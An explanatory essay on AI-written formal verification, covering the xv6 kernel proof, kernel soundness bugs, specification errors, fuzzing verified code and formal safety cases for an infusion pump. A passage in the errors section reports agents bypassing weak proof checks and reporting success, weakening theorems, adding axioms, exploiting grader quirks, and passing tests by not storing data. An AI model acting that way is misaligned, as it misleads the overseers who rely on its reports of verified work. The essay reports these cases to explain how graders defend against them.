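Opus 4.5 did much worse than its average on the hardest project, the server controller. Without the human lemmas, it proved only 41% of the controller tasks, at an average cost of $96 each. Proofs about the controller need long chains of lemmas and invariants stronger than the property being proved. Opus 4.5 is a year old, so newer models would probably do better. But the benchmark does not test whether models can divide a goal for the whole project into the right specification for each function. That step matters most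 for a whole system, and Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models are good at it.

The same applies to the tactic-by-tactic prover for seL4's theorems described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which was presented at OSDI, a leading operating systems conference. The prover cut the proof-writing that experts had to do by about 80%, but people had already written the theorems and arranged them to fit together.

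AI has proved many properties of models of distributed systems. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) took 16,459 pairs of a TLA+ model and a property from existing projects and translated them into Verus. A rule-based program produced 5,160 usable problems, and Claude proved 3,094 of them. Language models produced 12,352 usable translations, and Claude proved 492 of the 500 it tried. That rate is high partly because the 500 came from problems Claude had already proved in the rule-based translation. Some of the properties require that something eventually happens, which older TLA+ tools can rarely prove for large systems. None of these proofs covers the code that companies run, and Strelbytska and colleagues leave linking the models to that code for future work.

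Other researchers have had AI design the protocol or write the code. In *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026), GPT and Gemini models found FloodSet, a known protocol in which machines agree on a value by repeatedly sharing everything they have heard. For atomic commit, where either all machines make a change or none does, the models often needed people to check their protocols and supply counterexamples. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026), Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues had AI write distributed systems and their proofs together, and try new strategies when attempts failed. Some of the programs ran up to three times as fast as published verified systems.

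AI has also made more links available for refinement chains. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

### An operating system from the shell to the machine

One proof written by AI already spans a stack comparable to the light switch's. It covers xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT directed Claude agents that wrote the proof in Rocq. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus computer rental. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the whole development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a fifth of which other tools generated.

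The top theorem is about what appears on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a short list of errors. The theorem also covers commands that save, read and search files, even if the power fails at any moment and the machine restarts. It holds for eight cores running at once, with interrupts, and with a disk that writes directly to memory. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about open-source libraries relied on a model of Linux, but here the agents proved the kernel correct too. The proof is about the compiled files, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

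The agents joined the parts by assume-guarantee reasoning. Each kernel function has one file for its specification and another for its proof, which assumes the specifications of the functions that the kernel function calls. A third file replaces those assumptions with theorems about the called functions, and Rocq rejects the file if the theorems do not match the assumptions. This check exposed a bug in how two separately verified routines shared the console. As in the Fermat proof, a mistake in an intermediate definition cannot make the top theorem false.

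People still have to trust the definitions the top theorem depends on. These are about 4,600 lines, plus 21,000 lines generated from the official RISC-V model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 tests to compare their model of the machine with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences. One resembled the mistake in the dose-report example. The model's disk completed requests in order, but the emulator's disk could reorder them, so the model and the proof of the disk driver had to change.

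A system that printed nothing could still satisfy the theorem, though the researchers ran the system and confirmed that it prints. The theorem also does not rule out one program's secrets leaking to another. The chain of proofs ends at a model of the instruction set, whereas the light switch's chain continues into the design of the processor. No AI-written proof published by early December 2026 seems to extend from an application through an operating system to a processor's circuits.

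Updating the proofs took agents much less work than the person-year that seL4's team spent on one late feature. Recompiling the kernel moves its instructions to new addresses, which breaks many proofs. The agents adapted the proofs 26 times to new versions of xv6, typically in about 35 minutes. The longest repair took 12.2 hours, after a code change that also changed a specification.

People contributed far more to this proof than to the compiler proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed about 160,000 words of instructions, roughly three times the length of their paper. They found the agents good at proving a function correct when it had a clear specification, but poor at choosing the concepts in which to write specifications. For the file system, the agents at first described the contents of individual disk blocks throughout, and their proofs became too complicated to finish. They completed the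 proofs after the researchers told them to define files, directories and the tree that connects them, and to write the specifications in those terms. The researchers also had to work out which function owned which data when several cores shared it.

Several times, an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich attribute these failures to their own incomplete understanding of the problem. Each time, they discarded the work, wrote a more precise goal using what they had learned, and started again. For three of the hardest parts, including recovery after a power failure, they needed three attempts.

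## Errors that checked proofs have let through

Rocq would still have accepted the xv6 proof if its proof-checking kernel had been faulty, if someone had added a false axiom, or if the definitions in the top theorem had described the wrong machine. Such errors do not make a proof fail, so people have to look for them in other ways. They have found some at every layer of the trusted base, and AI agents did much of the searching in 2026.

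### False proofs that a kernel accepted

`False` is a proposition that has no proof. If a kernel ever accepts a proof of it, every other claim follows in one line:

```lean
theorem anything (claim : Prop) (h : False) : claim := h.elim
```

With such a bug, somebody could prove that the infusion pump is safe whatever its software does.

In 2026 Tristan Stérin set AI agents to search for proofs of `False` in both Lean and Rocq. They found seven in Rocq and none that Lean's official kernel accepted. Stérin cautioned that this does not show Lean is safer, because the agents had better tips on where to look in Rocq. Two bugs in Lean's kernel later came to light in July.

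Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean users can write metaprograms, programs that build definitions and proofs. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July (Lean, 2026), a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could make the kernel accept any theorem. Such a program could already fake a proof in cruder ways, so the bug added little danger. It did not affect comparator, one of the tools that checked the Fermat proof.

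The second bug did affect comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, eventually gives 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report, according to their account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

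The bug concerned types that refer to themselves from inside another type, such as a tree that consists of a list of smaller trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The kernel replaces `List Tree` with a helper type that it generates, and then checks the helper. Some types, unlike `List`, take a parameter that none of their values mention. The helper omitted such parameters, so the kernel never checked them and could accept a nonsensical expression there. An ordinary Lean file cannot exploit this, because another part of Lean checks the parameter before the kernel receives the definition. A metaprogram can skip that check and send the definition straight to the kernel.

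Independent kernels exist to catch this kind of bug, and nanoda, the one written in Rust, did check the parameter that Lean's kernel missed. But the Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because an unrelated bug made that version wrongly accept the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its developers had ported that part of the code.

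If two kernels each wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, only one faulty proof in a million would get past both. Using both kernels therefore protects well against honest mistakes, but much less well against an agent that tries thousands of ideas and keeps whatever passes, because one file can exploit a different bug in each kernel. For this reason, Lean (2026), in its release notes of 28 July, urges anyone who has to guard against malicious proofs to update both nanoda and Lean. Anyone can submit a new kernel to a public site described in a talk from Lean (2026). The site now tests kernels for the July bug with Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which a correct kernel must reject.

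### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

Lean can prove some claims by computing an answer. The kernel computes slowly, so a tactic called `native_decide` compiles the computation to machine code, runs it and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on all the compiled code the computation uses.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an invalid proof that Lean accepted. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. When the requested part began at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the result was empty, and prove with `native_decide`, which runs the compiled version, that it was not. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from this contradiction.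 Trail of Bits, a security company, found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days.

The false proof would fool only someone who relied on the tick Lean displays beside an accepted theorem. The command `#print axioms` showed that the proof depended on the three standard axioms and a fourth that `native_decide` had added.

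### A buffer of 23 bytes

Lean's compiled code matters again when somebody runs a verified program. The best-known case is lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib, which ten agents built. In simplified form, its theorem that decompression restores the original data is:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
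```

The theorem covers any data under a gigabyte, at any compression level. It does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, and it does not cover compressed files from other sources, which are the ones an attacker would send.

kirancodes.me describes a weekend spent attacking the program with Claude. The experiment removed the theorems and the documentation first, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, and they tried 105,823,818 inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

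One error in lean-zip was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. A ZIP file records the compressed size of each item, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the size of the file. A 156-byte file that recorded a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The standard `unzip` program checks the recorded size first.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To create an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for a header to the requested size. The sum has only 64 bits, so it wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴:

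```text
requested:  2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes
needed:     24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1)  =  2⁶⁴ + 23
reserved:   23 bytes
```

The program then read data into the 23 bytes as if they could hold the full requested size. This mistake, the same one as in Java's binary search, affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, not just lean-zip.

The round-trip theorem cannot explain all of the verified code's impressive result, because the fuzzers also fed the program damaged files that `compress` would never produce. Much of the protection must have come from the Lean language, which does not normally let a program read outside an array. kirancodes.me compares the experiment with a 2011 project that tested C compilers on random programs. That project found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisations but found some in the part that had no proof.

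### Proofs that nobody ran

The formal statements about a cryptographic library can contain errors even when there is a published standard to follow, and these can survive for years if the project never runs its own proofs. In February 2026 CE Labs, which develops the cryptographic library libcrux, wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) responded by reporting three errors, all in the formal statements about ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand quantum computers.

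ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to a few bits before sending them, and the receiver scales them back up. To round a division to the nearest whole number, we can add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder. For a received number y of d bits, the divisor is 2ᵈ:

```text
the standard:       (3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
libcrux's version:  (3329 × y + 1664) / 2^d
```

The number 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down, belongs in the formula for shrinking values, which divides by 3329. The specification also used it in the formula for expanding them. When values are shrunk to one bit, a received 0 should expand to 0, but the specification turns it into 832. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by claiming that the correct and incorrect expansion formulas disagree on every input. With 11 bits, for example, both turn 0 into 0.

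A second specification left out a conversion during encryption, so it added numbers in two incompatible representations. The Rust code was correct in both cases, and anyone who had tried to prove that it met the specification would have got stuck and noticed the error. But the project had configured F*, its proof language, to accept the relevant file without checking the proofs, which has the same effect as replacing every proof in it with `sorry`.

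The third error was a lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. A developer had added it in a change meant to remove an unproved assumption. The project skipped the lemma's file by default because the proofs in it were slow to check, but the project's status page listed the file as fully verified.

Symbolic Software was in a public quarrel with CE Labs and later released a rival to one of CE Labs' libraries, so this is one side's account. It gives the file and line of each error, so anyone can look them up. The two faulty specifications did not make the encryption itself wrong, but they left users without the proofs they thought they had. Symbolic Software had already reported more dangerous faults in code around the verified parts. In one, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero and made the program reuse values that must never repeat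 under the same key.

### At the edges of verified systems

The largest survey of such errors, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), predates AI provers. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash servers or return incorrect results.

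The paper, as quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reports that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols the machines use to coordinate, but found none.

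A specification can also require too little. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, mentions the question of whether a system may carry out the same request twice. Suppose a nurse's computer orders one dose from an infusion pump, receives no answer and sends the order again. If the specification does not require the pump to recognise the repeat, a verified pump may give two doses.

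Fonseca and colleagues contrasted the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems with the many known ones in unverified systems. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. The objection is sound, and the study's data do not allow that comparison. The result may also be different now, because proofs cost far less than in 2017 and the cost of testing has probably not fallen as much.

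Verification tools need testing too. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, call them "very difficult to get right". They look for missed alarms in Alive2, which compares a function before and after a compiler has optimised it. A missed alarm is a wrong optimisation that the tool accepts, and users have no reason to suspect one.

In a July 2026 project, AI agents wrote security software together with its proofs, producing about 77,700 lines in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for verification. The software includes several kinds of encryption, the TLS 1.3 protocol and a chat client, and it runs without an operating system. SPARK's automatic prover, GNATprove, confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. Supervising the agents took roughly a twentieth to a fortieth of the effort that comparable verification by hand would have taken.

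The agents proved that the output is correct for selected cryptographic functions. For everything else, they proved only that the program never fails while running, for example by dividing by zero or reading outside an array. Such a program can still encrypt a message wrongly. Some defects escaped GNATprove, and the project dealt with them by comparing outputs with published examples, connecting the software to other programs and having people review the specifications.

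When the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and reported success. Other agents have done the same by weakening a theorem, adding an axiom or exploiting a quirk of the grader. Graders therefore keep the theorem statements where the agent cannot edit them, allow only listed axioms and rebuild the whole project from a clean copy. These rules would have stopped the short Fermat proof, and a clean rebuild with every check switched on would have exposed the false lemma in libcrux. The rules would not have stopped the Collatz disproof, because the error was in the kernel, and they do not catch a specification that was wrong from the start, like those in CLEVER.

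### Testing beside proof

Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson's company Antithesis found flaws in its own code by testing it after verification, but does not describe them, so they may have been in parts that the proofs never covered. Antithesis also tested implementations of Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping identical records on several machines, and found bugs in every one, including HashiCorp's, according to an article quoted by skybrian in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*.

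The bugs broke Raft's main invariant, that no two machines ever apply different commands at the same position in the record. Researchers proved years ago that the protocol preserves this invariant, and Verdi includes a verified implementation. That proof does not cover a version of Raft that a company writes itself in another language.

On the podcast Signals and Threads, Wilson says the main difficulty in testing such systems is that the same inputs can produce different runs, because the timing of threads and network messages varies slightly. By Wilson's measurements, changing one bit in a Linux computer's memory changes its whole state within tens of microseconds. A tester may therefore see a failure once and never reproduce it.

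Antithesis runs the entire system inside a simulated computer that always behaves the same way given the same inputs, so testers can replay any failure exactly. They can also return to an interesting moment, such as just before a machine crashes, and try many continuations. At the database company FoundationDB, an earlier simulator of this kind gave a team of ten people the confidence to replace the component that keeps their machines in agreement. But Wilson agrees with the podcast's host that no testing budget covers an appreciable fraction of a large system's possible states. A proof can cover all of them if its premises are true.

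Testing is therefore most useful where it can expose a false premise. Evaluating libcrux's specification on the input 0 would have revealed the rounding error. The lean-zip fuzzers found the runtime bug because they ran the compiled program, including the C++ code that no theorem covered. For the infusion pump, engineers could cut the power after a dose but before the pump updates the count, repeat a network message, and measure what comes out of the tube.

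Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, but Help Net Security reported that it found almost none of the logic bugs in Anthropic's experiment. Tests can also be too weak, as specifications can. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that passed every test after making a database six times faster by no longer storing the data.

A theorem that stored data can be read back would have ruled that out. Lorica describes lean-zip as an example of using both kinds of check. Agents kept changing the program to make it faster, Lean rechecked the proof after each change, and benchmarks measured the speed. Lean-zip now compresses a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, while one Rust library takes 5.77 seconds, though other libraries are faster than both.

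June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4's proofs and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in Inc. Russia that developers can get a false sense of security when AI writes the specifications too. Tests don't remove that danger if the same agent derives them from the same specification. At least some of the tests' expected results have to come from elsewhere, such as a published standard, an older pump or the doctor who set the limit.

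## Turning an engineer's safety argument into a formal one

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine often want a safety case as well as test results and proofs. A safety case explains how all the evidence together shows that a system is acceptably safe. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues report in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A safety case is the closest thing most engineers have to a written proof about a whole system, so it is a natural place to start when formalising such an argument.

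### How engineers lay out the argument

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents an argument as a tree. Rectangles contain goals (claims about the system), parallelograms contain strategies (explanations of how a goal breaks down into smaller ones), and circles contain solutions (references to evidence). Other shapes record context and assumptions. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, much as `sorry` marks a missing proof in Lean. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

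Suppose the infusion pump delivers a drug continuously instead of in separate doses. Its designer says that it never delivers more than 10 mL in any hour, because the software caps the rate at 8 mL/h and a watchdog cuts the motor within 2 seconds if the software hangs. A watchdog is a separate timer circuit that the software has to keep resetting to show that it is still working. In GSN, the designer's argument looks roughly like this:

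```text
Goal G1: the pump never delivers more than 10 mL in any hour
└── Strategy: consider the software when it is running and when it hangs
    ├── Goal G2: while running, the software never allows more than 8 mL/h
    │   └── Solution: code review and test results
    └── Goal G3: if the software hangs, the watchdog cuts the motor within 2 s
        └── Solution: bench tests of the watchdog
```

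Evidence never makes a claim certain. If the watchdog cut the motor in all of 500 bench tests, it will probably do so next time, but it might not. A larger claim, though, can follow from smaller ones by logic alone, which makes that step certain. The step from G2 and G3 to G1 looks like this, since the software is either running or hung and the diagram covers both cases. Lean can check whether G1 follows.

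### The 10 mL limit as a theorem

"Any hour" has to mean every 3,600-second window, whenever it starts. The unit of volume in this file is 1/450 mL, the amount the pump delivers in one second at 8 mL/h, so that the arithmetic stays in whole numbers.

```lean
def total (f : Nat → Nat) (start : Nat) : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => total f start n + f (start + n)

theorem hourly_limit (flow hung : Nat → Nat)
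    (cap : ∀ t, flow t ≤ 1 + 149 * hung t)
    (few : ∀ t, total hung t 3600 ≤ 6) (t : Nat) :
    total flow t 3600 ≤ 4500 := by
  have bound : ∀ n, total flow t n ≤ n + 149 * total hung t n := by
    intro n
    induction n with
    | zero => simp [total]
    | succ n ih =>
      have := cap (t + n)
      simp only [total]
      omega
  exact Nat.le_trans (bound 3600) (by have := few t; omega)
```

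`flow t` is the volume delivered during second `t`, and `hung t` is 1 if the software is hung during that second and 0 otherwise. `total` adds up either one over a window. The assumption `cap` allows one unit a second while the software is running. While it is hung, only the motor's top speed of 1,200 mL/h limits the flow, so `cap` allows 150 units a second. The conclusion is that no window contains more than 4,500 units, which is 10 mL.

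The designer never mentioned the assumption `few`, that the software is hung for at most six seconds in any hour. The proof fails without it, because the best available bound is 3,600 units plus 149 for every second the software is hung. At top speed, a two-second hang delivers up to 0.67 mL. The hour's total can reach 9.99 mL with three such hangs and 10.65 mL with four, so G1 can be false even when G2 and G3 are both true.

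The diagram does not cover what happens after the watchdog cuts the motor. If the circuit restarts the software automatically and the fault is still there, the software will soon hang again. With ten seconds to restart and two seconds before each cut, the software would hang 300 times in an hour and the pump would deliver 200 mL. Letting only a nurse restart it is not enough either, because a busy nurse may well restart it a fourth time. The designer could have the circuit keep the motor off for the rest of the hour after a third hang, as long as the circuit keeps its count through the restarts.

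The theorem is still about a simplified pump. For example, the model represents time in whole seconds, so a real two-second hang that starts halfway through a second would overlap three of them. A more careful version would treat time as continuous.

### Where each premise comes from

Behind `cap` and `few` are several claims about the pump, and they need different kinds of support.

| Premise | What could support it |
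|---|---|
| While running, the software never commands more than 8 mL/h | proof about the code |
| The software resets the watchdog only if its control loop is working | proof about the code |
| The circuit signals the motor to stop within 2 seconds of the last reset | proof about a model of the circuit |
| The circuit allows at most three hangs an hour | proof about a model of the circuit, once somebody has designed this feature |
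| The motor stops when it receives the signal | measurement |
| The motor cannot pump faster than 1,200 mL/h, and each turn delivers the expected volume | measurement |
| Fluid moves only when the motor turns | missing from the argument |
| The drug in the bag has the concentration that the nurse entered | missing from the argument |

AI can already write proofs like those in the first four rows, given a specification and a model. The measured values need a safety margin before they go into the proof. Somebody had to think of the last two rows before anyone could prove or measure them.

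Because the bag hangs above the patient, the drug can drain into the patient with the motor off if the tubing slips out of the pump's grip while the line is open. Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem does not cover this draining under either meaning of `flow`. If `flow` means fluid that the motor pushes, the theorem is true but ignores the draining. If it means fluid that enters the patient, the assumption `cap` is false whenever the bag drains, so the theorem does not apply.

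A wrongly entered concentration is harder to notice because every claim about volume stays true. If the drug is ten times as concentrated as the nurse entered, 8 mL/h delivers ten times the intended dose. The goal is then wrong, because the theorem limits millilitres of fluid and the doctor cares about milligrams of drug.

### Should every step follow by logic?

John Rushby of SRI International and Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, want the reasoning steps in a safety case to be strictly deductive, even when people write them in English. They set out the approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), and in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) they argue that if the smaller claims merely "strongly suggest" the larger one, the step is fallacious or a claim is missing. Under that rule, a reviewer should reject the step from G2 and G3 to G1 until the designer adds a premise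 about repeated hangs.

Each step can also have a side-claim, which states the conditions that make the step valid. If an argument deals with hazards one at a time, its side-claim must be that it covers every hazard, both singly and in combination. For the pump, the side-claim might be that fluid moves only when the software or a hang drives the motor. An engineer who has to defend that claim, and not just G2 and G3, is more likely to notice that gravity can also move fluid.

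Evidence normally enters a safety case in two steps. First, the watchdog's test report supports a claim about what somebody measured, for example that the motor stopped within 2 seconds in 500 tests. Engineers then use that claim to support the more useful one that the motor will always stop in time. Complex proofs stay outside the safety case, which cites them as evidence in the same way, along with reasons to trust the tools. A Lean proof of `hourly_limit` would therefore be one piece of evidence in the pump's safety case.

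Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. A rebutting defeater, such as a report of a bag that drained by gravity, is evidence against a claim. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that all the bench tests used a new battery, weakens the support for a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby require the developers to answer every defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. They consider a case finished when they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. The structure is strict enough for software to check some of it, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes analysing such cases with a logic-programming engine.

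Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that a deductive form gains much. In most safety cases, engineers argue that they searched adequately for hazards and dealt with all those they found, so they have dealt with all hazards. An accident from an overlooked hazard would refute that conclusion. Replacing the first premise with "the engineers found all the hazards" makes the argument deductive, but moves the uncertainty into that premise. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept that, but they favour the deductive form because it puts the doubtful claim in writing, where reviewers can challenge it. This seems to me a real but modest advantage.

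### Which mistakes a proof checker could catch

The value of formalising safety cases depends partly on what is usually wrong with them. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight studied three industrial safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and found that fallacies were common. Graydon lists the counts for each kind of fallacy, which are shown here with invented examples about the pump.

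| Fallacy | Instances | What it might look like for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The code passed its unit tests, so it always responds in time. |
| Ambiguous language | 10 | "Rate" means the commanded rate in one claim and the actual flow in another. |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The case leaves out a test in which the watchdog failed. |
| Red herring | 5 | The company has made pumps for 40 years. |
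| Hasty generalisation | 4 | Ten pumps stayed under the limit, so every pump will. |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The watchdog works, so the software cannot hang. |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | The software and the watchdog each work, so the pump is safe. |

None of these seven kinds is strictly a formal fallacy, which is a flaw that would be visible even if meaningless symbols replaced all the words. A proof checker processes only the symbols. Graydon gives the example of the fictional Desert Bank. From the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a logic program derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river.

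Graydon also surveyed 20 papers that proposed formalising safety arguments or similar ones. None offered substantial evidence that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, or that the errors a machine could detect were common in practice. One drawback is that managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may be unable to read the formal version. Graydon suggested measuring the benefits and drawbacks, for instance by timing volunteers as they review formal and informal versions of the same argument.

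This criticism is strongest against formalisations like the following:

```lean
theorem pump_is_safe (Capped Watched Safe : Prop)
    (rule : Capped → Watched → Safe)
    (h1 : Capped) (h2 : Watched) : Safe :=
  rule h1 h2
```

Lean accepts this proof, but it shows nothing about the pump, because all the engineering is in the assumption `rule`, which is false. `hourly_limit` exposed the problem with restarts, a fallacy of composition (one of the kinds in the table), because it contains volumes and times instead of a single symbol for "safe". Graydon is right that a prover cannot determine how two parts interact in the real world, but once somebody has put the cap and the watchdog into the same arithmetic, the proof has to account for their combined effect.

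A group of security researchers in Graydon's survey proposed a useful compromise. They write the main line of the argument in formal logic and support each premise with an informal argument in English. Some of their industrial partners saw no point in the formal part and wanted to write only the informal arguments. For the pump, skipping the formal part would have meant collecting good evidence for G2 and G3 without noticing that they are not enough.

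### Barriers that fail together

`hourly_limit` assumes the watchdog always works. In practice, engineers estimate how often each barrier fails. Suppose the software loses control of the motor once in 10,000 treatments, and the watchdog fails to respond once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both happen once in 10 million treatments.

But suppose the processor and the watchdog share a clock. If the clock stops, the software hangs and the watchdog stops counting, so it never cuts the motor. Even if this accounts for only 1% of the software's failures, the combined risk is about eleven times higher:

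```text
independent:   1/10,000 × 1/1,000                      =  1 in 10,000,000
shared clock:  1/10,000 × (1/100 + 99/100 × 1/1,000)   ≈  1 in 910,000
```

Lean can check both calculations, but which one describes the pump depends on how the pump is wired. A diagram with separate branches for the software and the watchdog makes that question easy to overlook.

Two programs can also fail together without sharing any hardware, because an unusual input that defeats one is often difficult for the other too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, treat it as well known that nobody can assume the failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed an exception for a system with one ordinary channel and one so simple that it may have no faults.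 The chance that both fail is then at most the chance that the ordinary channel fails, multiplied by the chance that the simple one has any faults. Multiplying is safe here because whether the simple channel has faults is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary with the difficulty of the input.

Formal proof helps here because a proof about a small watchdog gives good reason to think its logic is perfect. It would not help if the shared clock failed, because that is a hardware fault.

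Proof also makes up for the limits of testing. Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to be so rare that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at about one failure per billion flying hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about 115,000 years. But if proofs and other evidence have already made them 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, they can expect about ten more failure-free hours for each one they observe in testing.

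Engineers can also try to put a number on their confidence in a whole safety case. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that confidence differently for different kinds of step. Suppose testing makes an engineer 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and automatic analysis of the source makes them 90% confident of the same thing. If the two methods miss problems independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. But if the analysis would also miss every problem that testing misses, confidence stays at 95%.

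Their formula then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result falls to 89.5%, which is lower than for testing alone. Extra evidence should not make an engineer less confident, so the formula looks too cautious in this case.

Graydon and Michael Holloway had examined 12 such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. In one example, they cut the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their approach would reject such an argument as unsound before calculating any confidence, and that their formula would in any case give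 0.009%. This answers the example, but Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked cases, not the experiments with practitioners that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

### Proofs about flow, motion and heat

A pump's software acts in separate steps, but the fluid flows continuously. Computer scientists call such a combination a hybrid system. The prover KeYmaera X uses a logic designed for them, in which a program can contain differential equations. With volume in millilitres and time in hours, the pump's cap looks like this:

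```text
volume = 0 ∧ time = 0  →
  [ ( rate := * ;  ?(0 ≤ rate ≤ 8) ;  {volume' = rate, time' = 1} )* ]
    volume ≤ 8 · time
```

The controller picks any rate, and the test marked `?` keeps only rates from 0 to 8. The fluid then flows at that rate for any length of time, and the star repeats the whole cycle any number of times. The square brackets mean that the last line must hold after every possible run. It holds at the start, when both sides are 0. While the fluid flows, the left side grows by at most 8 an hour and the right side by exactly 8, so the last line remains true. Comparing rates of growth like this also works for many equations that nobody can solve exactly.

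The physical assumption here is that fluid flows at the rate the controller chose (`volume' = rate`). A draining bag would break it. Engineers can check such assumptions while the system runs, for example with a flow sensor that stops the pump when the measured flow differs from the modelled rate. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies both a proof of this kind and runtime monitoring to a controller that steers a self-driving vehicle along a series of points.

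Writing the model is often the hardest part. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write formal models for 20 difficult undergraduate problems about motion. KeYmaera X checked the syntax of each formal model, and the language model had up to three chances to repair it. A second program then checked whether the formal model led to the known answer. Counting the best of five attempts, GPT-4o succeeded on 20% of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45% and o3 on 70%. o3's best attempts at the other six problems may have been right but were too complex for the checker.

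One of the problems shows how much a short description can leave out. A point covers half a distance at speed v₀. It covers the rest at v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. The textbook gives the average speed as 2v₀(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₀ + v₁ + v₂). A plausible first model allowed every stage to last zero time, so any average speed counted as correct. After Kabra and colleagues fixed this, the textbook's answer still did not match, because it holds only if the distance is not zero and both v₀ and v₁ + v₂ are positive, and the book states none of these conditions.

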